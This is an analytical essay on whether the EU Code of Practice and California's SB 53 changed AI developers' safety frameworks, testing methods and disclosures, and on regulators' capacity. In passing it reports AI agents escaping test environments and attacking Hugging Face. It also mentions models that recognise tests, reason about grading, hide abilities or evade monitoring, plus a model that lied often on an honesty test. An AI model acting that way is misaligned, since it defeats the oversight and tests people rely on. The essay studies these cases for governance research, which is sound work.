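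Waldman and the privacy officers could both be right. A chief privacy officer can have senior management's attention and a demanding policy that an engineer three levels down has never read. An AI developer could have an influential head of safety while the staff preparing a release treat the question list as a form to fill in. But Waldman's studies also rely mostly on interviews, and he did not choose his subjects to represent the whole industry, so the studies show that symbolic compliance exists but not how common it is.

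Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly came closer to measuring results in a 2006 study of 708 private American workplaces over three decades, which compared employers' diversity programmes with the share of women and Black people in management. Diversity training and evaluations had the least effect. Programmes that made particular people or committees responsible for progress had the broadest effect and made the other programmes work better. Structures built to satisfy a vague law can therefore work, but an outsider needs outcome data to tell which ones do, and judges usually saw only the structures.

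### The safety case for Nimrod XV230

An official British inquiry traced one attempt to show that safety was adequate, from its first draft to a disaster. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The hazard came from the original design and two later modifications, and had existed for years.

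The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators also require safety cases for offshore oil platforms. The writer must show that the risks are acceptable but has considerable freedom in how to show it. Safety cases are therefore a response to an open-ended duty, and an old and well-studied one.

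The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning it had not shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified". According to Haddon-Cave, it did not tell the ministry how many hazards were in either group when it handed over the work.

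The project team had given the task to a fairly junior member of staff with too little supervision. The team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself, on grounds that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to provide independent advice, but Haddon-Cave found that it supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

The team also had a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought that this should have alerted people to the wider danger, but they treated it largely as an isolated fault, and the team did not connect it to the safety case. Measure 7.6 of the EU Code of Practice is meant to prevent this mistake by requiring developers to reopen their assessment when events undermine it.

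Critics of safety cases think the format itself encourages such failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that people who must show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather they tried to show that the system is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was badly done, and that the crash is weak evidence against good ones. Haddon-Cave's findings support them. He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He did not recommend abolishing safety cases.

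This defence is fair, but if every safety case that misses a fatal hazard counts as badly done, no accident can ever be evidence against the method. Judging the method in practice requires knowing how often ordinary staff with deadlines and budgets produce a good safety case. An inquiry into a single crash can't show this, because nobody holds an inquiry into a safety case that prevented an accident.

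Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that whoever wrote them would start by looking for danger. He said they should be short and easy to understand, and that the organisation should write them itself, with help from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also recommended an independent regulator for military airworthiness and clear personal responsibility for safety. The ministry established the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

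### Who can make a company look harder

The Nimrod project team and the privacy officers differed most obviously in rank. A chief privacy officer could take an objection to senior management, while the person managing the safety case was too junior to do much about a large contractor. At an AI company, the researcher who proposes the controlled trial needs enough authority to delay a launch if the trial goes badly. A law can require a company to give someone that authority without specifying which test to run. That person may exaggerate the legal danger to keep their influence, but this is probably a smaller problem than having nobody who can object.

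The officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed also benefited from an enforcer whose next step was hard to predict. Random rejections would not have the same effect, for the reason shown in the simple economic model. Unpredictability helps if companies know that good work will pass but don't know which part of it officials will examine. The AI Office might inspect the raw data from biology tests one year and try to break a model's safeguards the next. Car makers faced similar uncertainty, though with some warning, when the insurers' institute moved its crash test to the passenger's side.

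Someone also has to look for faults and be willing to report them to whoever is paying. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock note that people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent, so a reviewer who is hostile from the start may get less information. The Nimrod's independent adviser had the opposite problem and was too accommodating. Haddon-Cave also criticised audits that check only whether an organisation has followed its procedures. The yearly audit in Illinois's new AI law could become that kind of audit, because it checks whether the developer has complied. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran all 300 biology questions, as it had promised in its framework, without checking whether the questions can identify a dangerous model.

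## The compliance documents AI developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two safety frameworks, one written to comply with the new laws and one for the company's own policy. At both companies, the compliance document appears to contain fewer firm commitments than the policy document. The companies could be doing the minimum the law requires, but they could also be cautious because the law is new. Developers were also already writing vague frameworks before California made frameworks compulsory.

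### OpenAI's disputed wording

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical and attaches safeguards to each rating. In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that the release broke SB 53. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. According to Midas, a High rating in cybersecurity also obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Midas said OpenAI did not appear to have these in place before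 the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In a note in the system card, it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that the model lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Midas added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

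OpenAI's reading, whether or not it is correct, rewards weak measurement, because a better test of long-range autonomy could have added to the company's obligations but not reduced them. The company admits in the card that it has no robust test of this capability, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. The same caution about autonomy would have required the disputed safeguards. OpenAI was monitoring how its staff used the model, but it conceded that this worked only after the fact and was not adequate protection against the internal risks.

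Fortune (2026) reported that experts raised this doubt again in July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment.

### A framework for the "baseline" requirements

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now presents as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI says the document is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws". The company still uses the Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go beyond the law.

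The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of ability for each risk except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets out no tiers.

Only three of OpenAI's promises in the document have a deadline:

- It will publish a list of material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days.
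- It will reassess the framework at least every 12 months.
- It will decide every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models, with three exceptions.

All three promises concern paperwork and closely follow the laws. Outsiders could check a few others, such as OpenAI's promise to publish details of its risk assessments when it launches a model. But most of the promises about safety itself depend on OpenAI's judgment. The word "appropriate" appears more than a dozen times, including in the clauses on safeguards and safety margins. OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, and "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments.

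For example, a model reaches the second biology tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help they could not have got from the tools available in 2021. The controlled trial with novices would measure almost exactly this. OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" but doesn't commit to a trial, so it could still rely on a question list and argue that the list is good enough.

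OpenAI also commits to keeping the framework "state-of-the-art". Safety staff can propose updates, but the legal department oversees the process and decides with other teams which updates are required. Lawyers are well placed to judge what a regulator will accept, but researchers are more likely to notice a better biology test.

The February accusation would have been much harder to make under this document. GPT-5.3-Codex would probably belong in the second cyber tier, whose description closely resembles the older framework's definition of High. But OpenAI lists no safeguards for any tier and commits only to implementing "appropriate safety mitigations". Midas would have had to argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inappropriate, rather than point out that a required one was missing.

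Midas still found a commitment it could check. In September it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and then GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them. Midas was most concerned about loss of control, which it said the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied and pointed to the findings in its system cards.

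OpenAI has some defence for not publishing tiers, because it promised "details of these assessments" without specifically mentioning tiers, and it had no manipulation tiers to publish. For cyberattacks, the omission may be merely formal, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra as Critical and described abilities that closely match the company's third cyber tier.

The gap on loss of control is more serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an alignment section with relevant tests but doesn't give the tier OpenAI thinks the model has reached. The third tier describes a model that monitoring can't reliably catch evading human control. Whatever OpenAI's reason for leaving out the tier, it avoided both an alarming admission that Astra had reached the third tier and a lower rating that critics could check.

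### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic put its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain a voluntary statement of what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law.

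Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project considers the compliance document much weaker than the other. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she alleges that the compliance document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the company designed the document to be easy to satisfy.

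A company can reasonably keep its voluntary safety policy separate from its legal compliance document. Legal definitions of catastrophic risk and of covered models may not match the company's own, as OpenAI points out about its frameworks. A company can also set more ambitious targets in a voluntary policy if it doesn't fear a penalty for missing them, although it can then drop those targets without breaking the law.

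In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Anthropic publicly explained the decision at length. SB 53 would not have prevented the change even if the commitment had been in the company's compliance framework, because the act lets developers revise their frameworks.

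Gallagher recounts that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account suggests that a precise promise can distort measurement even without a legal penalty, because a company that admits its model has crossed a threshold may have to slow down while its competitors continue. The German banks had a similar reason to underestimate their borrowers' risk.

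*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments a company would not follow. That is fair, but a company could use the same argument to abandon any commitment once it becomes burdensome. Anthropic has since added some checkable commitments. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

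### How five frameworks changed in 2026

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, one commitment at a time. The table shows the material changes in five revisions published after SB 53 took effect.

| Framework | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
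| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened, while the other three developers did the reverse. Some of the changes that weakened Anthropic's commitments may be less serious than they look, because it moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document, where they may be easier for a regulator to enforce.

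Across the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. The share was 78% before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards, so the law doesn't seem to have started the trend. Developers also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, the improvements slightly outnumber the losses.

These totals are a rough guide, because abandoning a promise to pause counts the same as narrowing a reporting duty. Zhu also relied on language models for much of the coding, and nobody else checked it by hand.

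Zhu found that developers' own explanations failed to identify 64% of material changes clearly, and that developers were more likely to leave out weakenings than improvements. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company publishes a list of the changes, but it withdrew the first three versions from its website, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

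Some revisions also replaced numbers with general language. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In a revision before SB 53 took effect, it changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

### Why precise promises cost more

One of Gallagher's cases shows why a developer might prefer general language. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score was over the limit.

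In its framework, Google DeepMind promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google updated its Deep Think system in February 2026. The updated system scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told Midas that the earlier evaluations still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. Gallagher considers this an evasion. But Google could at least argue about what "material" means, whereas xAI had specified a number.

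SB 53 adds a possible penalty to this embarrassment, which gives developers another reason to remove numbers. But it can't be the reason so many frameworks were vague before it took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions such as pausing development.

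Those scores are low partly because the field is new, and developers can't easily promise tests that nobody has invented. But they could have promised much more without inventing anything, since a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU Code. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, will never have to keep the promises in it. The November 2025 version also draws on SB 53 and marks which passages come from which law. It includes a promise to run light tests each time effective computing power doubles. The August version set one cyber threshold at a model that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. OpenAI's cyber tiers contain no such number, although OpenAI and METR were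 working from much the same rules.

However, METR did not recommend its own template. In the November version, it said it did not think the draft was state of the art or would reduce risks to an acceptable level, and that it would not necessarily give the same advice if there were no regulations. Evidently, experts can work through the rules clause by clause without believing that the result is safe.

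A developer that copied the template might not pass. METR warned that the draft might not fully comply, and left some sections for developers to fill in. The Code also requires each signatory's framework to be state of the art, and METR says its template is not. The template is some evidence that good-looking compliance documents are easy to write, but weaker evidence that regulators will accept them.

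### What a vague framework can cost

A vague framework still carries risks for the developer. Researchers can give it a low public score, and regulators can object to what it leaves out. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so the AI Office could question OpenAI's lack of tiers for it even if OpenAI keeps every promise. California has fewer grounds to object, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe their approach.

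General assurances can also lead to a lawsuit. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over the July escape, in which the company's AI agents attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of secure test environments and robust monitoring, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The state relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, so it doesn't have to show that OpenAI breached an SB 53 framework.

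OpenAI's lobbying in August 2026 also complicates the sceptical view. The company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*) and said the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). A developer that wanted only the lowest possible standard would have little reason to do this. But a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI hopes that compatible state laws will eventually become a national standard. It could have made stricter promises in its own framework without waiting for California, but those would have bound only OpenAI.

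## Whether AI developers took up newer safety methods because of the duties

No published study isolates the effect of the new duties on developers' safety methods. The public record suggests that the EU Code of Practice led OpenAI to put harmful manipulation back among the risks its written commitments cover, and it may have sped up Google DeepMind's tests for the same risk. Most of the evidence on other practices that the Code made compulsory is in reports that developers send only to the AI Office.

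The timing also makes it hard to judge whether the duties caused developers to change their methods. Developers knew about the Code in advance because, according to Campos, its drafting took about ten months and included more than ten workshops with them. Article 55 applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. A developer could have changed its methods at any of these points, or for reasons unrelated to the law.

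### What developers already did

Much of the Code describes what leading developers were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the published documents of more than a dozen companies. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. A developer that now reports adversarial testing before a release might therefore have done the testing even without the law.

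Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had tested its models extensively and published system cards "for years".

A passage in a company document doesn't show that the company did the work well, or did it every time. Some companies may also have written these documents with the coming law in mind. If so, the comparison understates the Code's influence.

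A duty could also make companies more consistent in what they already do. Campos thought evaluation was among companies' most advanced areas, but complained that they did it erratically. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, and OpenAI put o3 into a research tool before publishing the model's card. Stelling and colleagues noted in their study of twelve frameworks that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

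Google DeepMind did better with its next major model, publishing its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, the month it released the model. The duty may have caused this improvement, but embarrassment over the previous release could also explain it. The improvement was also incomplete, since Google at first relied on old evaluations for its much stronger Deep Think update three months later.

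### Scenarios and estimates of risk

Changes in practices that were rare before the Code are the better test. One such practice is writing down risk scenarios, which describe step by step how a model could lead to serious harm. In August 2025 Campos said that companies almost never published such scenarios, and named Meta as the exception. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model carries out an entire break-in to a company's network without human help, even though the company has installed every security update and follows best practice.

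A good scenario helps a developer choose its tests. If it identifies laboratory work as a would-be attacker's hardest step, the developer can see why to run the controlled trial with novices rather than rely on 300 biology questions, which would miss that step. Outsiders can also dispute a scenario more easily than a general reference to biological threats.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on risk modelling in December 2025, four months after Article 55 took effect. Meta scored highest at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%, and no other developer scored above 29%. Meta's lead is hard to credit to the Code, because Meta had refused to sign it and was publishing scenarios before it applied.

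Estimates of how likely and how severe a harm would be are rarer still. Campos gave an example of what the Code's drafters had in mind. A developer might say that, even with its safeguards in place, there is a 1% to 10% chance that someone will misuse its model to kill more than a thousand people. He suspected that some companies already made such estimates but kept them private for fear of bad publicity. He expected that governments would see them under the Code, but that the public probably would not.

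Stelling and colleagues found no probability or severity scores for risk scenarios in any of the twelve frameworks. Every developer also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. But outsiders cannot tell a developer that sends careful estimates to the AI Office from one that makes none. Even the AI Office may receive little numerical detail, since the Code accepts qualitative estimates.

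### Tests for harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions. It is one of the four risks that every signatory must consider. In December 2025, Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve developers whose framework covered all four.

Google DeepMind added manipulation to the risks covered by its framework in September 2025, about ten weeks after the final Code appeared. It attributed the update as a whole to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and "evolving best practices" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its November report on Gemini 3 Pro covered manipulation. In March 2026 the company published a study of manipulation and said it had based its tests of Gemini 3 Pro and other models on the study's evaluations (Google DeepMind, 2026).

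This is the clearest public example of a developer taking up a rare kind of test soon after the duty began. The timing is consistent with the duty having prompted the test, but also with the company's own account. Research on manipulation takes months, so the company's staff may have started before anyone knew what the final Code would require. The company still calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory.

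OpenAI's case points more directly to the law. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. The April 2025 version dropped it and left it to other company policies. OpenAI then brought the risk back, as manipulation, in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it introduced as an explanation of how its practices align with "emerging legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Those requirements probably prompted the change, since OpenAI added the risk to this document and not to its voluntary one.

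But the commitment is limited, because OpenAI set no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, opens with ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, which are the categories in the voluntary framework. OpenAI may have sent the AI Office more on manipulation than it published. On the public evidence, the Code changed which risks OpenAI writes about but not how it decides whether to release a model.

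Testing for a risk doesn't guarantee that developers will reduce it either. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models try to talk people into harmful or conspiratorial beliefs when asked to. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried about a quarter of the time on unambiguously harmful topics. In the later tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever did, but Gemini had become worse.

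All three developers had signed the same Code, so the Code can't by itself explain why two of them improved and Google DeepMind did not. Google DeepMind did worst, although it had published the most about testing for manipulation. The comparison isn't entirely fair to it, because its threshold concerns how powerful a model's manipulation is, not how readily the model attempts it.

### Methods that the law did not name

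Developers seem to have adopted some methods not named in the law at least as quickly as the ones that were. This suggests that the duties were not the main reason developers adopted new methods.

One newer method tests whether a model can detect that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability, so the developer can't trust the result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1) tracks a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. OpenAI lists findings about awareness of testing among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, and also reports on "metagaming", in which the model reasons about how it will be graded.

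The Code doesn't name these tests, but it does require signatories to use state-of-the-art methods that minimize deception by the model during evaluation, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out. A developer might therefore test for awareness partly to meet this requirement. It would have a good reason to do so even without the Code, because its other test results are much less useful if the model changed its behavior when it recognized it was being tested.

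Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has followed a similar course. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that its safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included interpretability techniques for the first time. These techniques can help researchers check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test. The announcement came just after Article 55 took effect, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the law prompted the change, because Anthropic had been doing interpretability research for years and was unlikely to wait for a law before using it.

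The alignment training described in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, is further from anything the law requires. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases resembling the test also improved the test score, but didn't improve results in separate audits.

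Anthropic looked for training that worked beyond the test cases, although the Code calls only for "appropriate" safeguards. A developer aiming for minimal compliance could have trained on the test cases to get a good score and stopped there. The experiments show that Anthropic invented and tested a stronger method without a specific legal requirement. They don't show that it used the method routinely, and a general duty to reduce risk may have been one of many reasons for funding the work.

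The comparison between named and unnamed methods is rough because developers have reasons apart from the law to prefer some methods over others. Researchers like working on interpretability, and its results make good papers. Few people would want to write that a product has a 3% chance of contributing to a massacre, and developers would like even less to see that estimate in a newspaper. Developers might therefore be slow to adopt quantitative risk estimates even under a law that was working, and might not adopt them at all without one.

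### Signatories and the rest

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as full signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", TechInformed reported. It has therefore promised the same safety measures as the full signatories. Meta had not signed, nor had the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

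These companies don't form a clean comparison group, because Article 55 applies whether or not a company has signed, and the signatories chose to sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. That offer was most attractive to developers that already did most of what the Code required. If signatories now use better methods, they may have been using them before they signed.

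*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, an academic project by Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how the two groups' models behave. The researchers tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which they sorted into the Code's four risks. Because models may have memorised published questions, the researchers reworded the questions and placed them in simulated working situations. The table shows scores out of 100, where higher is safer.

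| Developer | Signed the safety chapter | All four risks | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 73.5 | 59.8 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 67.5 | 55.4 |
| xAI | Yes | 59.6 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | No | 59.3 | 48.1 |
| Google | Yes | 50.9 | 37.4 |
| Alibaba | No | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| Meta | No | 33.9 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek | No | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| Mistral | Yes | 17.9 | 26.7 |

The five signatories score about 54 on average and the other four about 43. The signatories range from first place to last, and Z.ai, which did not sign, scored above Google. With only nine developers, an 11-point difference could easily reflect their budgets or the choice of models. The scores also measure how a model responds, not how its developer tested it, so a company can run an excellent controlled trial and still release a model that scores badly.

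Meta's conduct is another reason not to treat refusal to sign the European Code as indifference. The 2026 revision of its framework added more commitments than any other revision Zhu traced, though this too could be a response to law, since California's SB 53 covers developers whether or not they signed the Code. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter but published no account of what had changed in any of the four revisions of its framework that Zhu examined.

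### Other reasons to adopt a method

Safety incidents are the most serious rival explanation for changes developers made in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. A developer that improved its monitoring that autumn could have been reacting to the attack, to the new powers or to both. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra explains how one evaluation, which gives the model a staged chance to misbehave, relates to the Hugging Face incident.

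Safety duties can also contribute to changes that follow an incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to recent incidents. A developer that expects such questions has more reason to learn from an incident.

Developers may also take up newer methods because they have become cheaper, an explanation that is easier to overlook. Emmerson and colleagues covered all four of the Code's risks with public benchmarks and used AI models to grade many of the answers. The AI graders agreed with human graders about as often as the humans agreed with each other. If a university group can do this, a frontier developer can do it for a trivial share of its budget, so its choice to do so is weak evidence of legal pressure. Adopting controlled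 trials would be stronger evidence, because they still require laboratories, volunteers and months of work.

Reputation and customers also give developers reasons to adopt safety methods. Banks don't want to buy a model that criminals can easily turn against them, and a developer known for careless releases may struggle to hire safety researchers. Some staff believe in safety work regardless of the law. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, two years before Article 55 of the EU AI Act applied.

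Many experts think these motives have not been enough. More than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers, helped set out research priorities after a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not help enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. This is expert judgment and does not measure the effect of any law, but it suggests that developers often fail to adopt methods that already exist, which is the problem the duties are supposed to address.

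### A study that could isolate the effect

Zhu's work on framework revisions comes closest to a before-and-after test. In three revisions before SB 53 took effect, developers' explanations failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes. In five revisions afterwards, the figure was 67%, even though the act requires developers to give reasons. These figures show no improvement, but Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. The measure also concerns what developers disclose about their promises, and a developer that discloses poorly could still test well.

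A better study would follow individual methods. The AI Office could run one using the public register of state-of-the-art measures that The Future Society has proposed. If its experts approved eight new methods of similar cost but had time to prepare guidance on only four this year, they could choose the four at random, announce them, and keep the others confidential until the next year.

Researchers would then record which of the eight methods each developer began using routinely. Suppose four of the eight came into use across the industry during the first year. If the announcement had no effect, the chance that they would be exactly the four announced methods is 1 in 70. Such a result would be hard to attribute to customers, incidents or falling costs, because those should affect announced and unannounced methods alike.

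Under this design, a useful method might go unannounced for a year, which is acceptable only if the office couldn't have handled all eight methods at once. Developers might also guess which methods were next and adopt them early, which would make the announcement look less effective than it was. The researchers would need confidential access to the model reports, because public system cards leave out too much.

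Internal records could fill some of the gap sooner. If a safety team asked for $2 million for a controlled trial, it probably explained why the company should pay, and managers may have recorded why they agreed or refused. A request that cited Measure 3.2 would be much better evidence of the law's influence than a blog post published after the decision. Requests written before anyone expected a regulator to read them would be the most informative.

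## What regulators can tell apart, and their first enforcement steps

As of 6 December 2026, neither the European Commission nor California had publicly rejected an AI developer's safety test or safeguard as too weak. The Commission had sent developers requests for information and was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments. Developers therefore don't know whether officials can tell a strong method from a weak one. In the simple economic model, officials' ability to do so largely determined whether the controlled trial was worth paying for.

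### What officials need to be able to do

An official has to notice when a developer has made only a weak attempt to find out what its model can do. Suppose a hypothetical developer reports that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking problems. The official should ask how many attempts the model had. If it has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve about 89% of the problems when given ten attempts at each. A real attacker can try ten times and give the model better tools, so the 20% figure is accurate but understates the danger. An official who has run such tests is probably more likely to think of this question than one who has only read about them.

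Officials also need to be able to rerun a test, which requires access to the model, preferably including a version without its safeguards, along with computing power and staff who can set up the tools. Rerunning can expose a mistake or a convenient choice of settings, but not a badly chosen test, because the 300 biology questions will produce much the same score whoever asks them. Officials could hardly repeat the controlled trial, which involves months of laboratory work with volunteers, so they would have to examine its design and raw data instead.

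Finally, officials need to know what other developers do. The AI Office receives signatories' confidential model reports, so an official who reads that one developer has run the trial can ask the others why they haven't. Critics who see only the public system cards often lack the information to do this. The proposed register of state-of-the-art measures would make such comparisons easier.

But comparing the reports takes time. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines.

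### How many people the regulators have

Five days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. They expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies, so a staff of 36 would provide about two to seven people per company, and a staff of 100 about seven to twenty.

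Other counts are slightly higher. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI safety team had 38 of the office's 145 staff. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Cybersecurity specialists are well qualified to question the 20% score on hacking problems but may be less able to judge a biology trial.

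The office may grow by 38 staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described them as part of an expansion already under way, but according to Soares they were a Commission proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would still have well under 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

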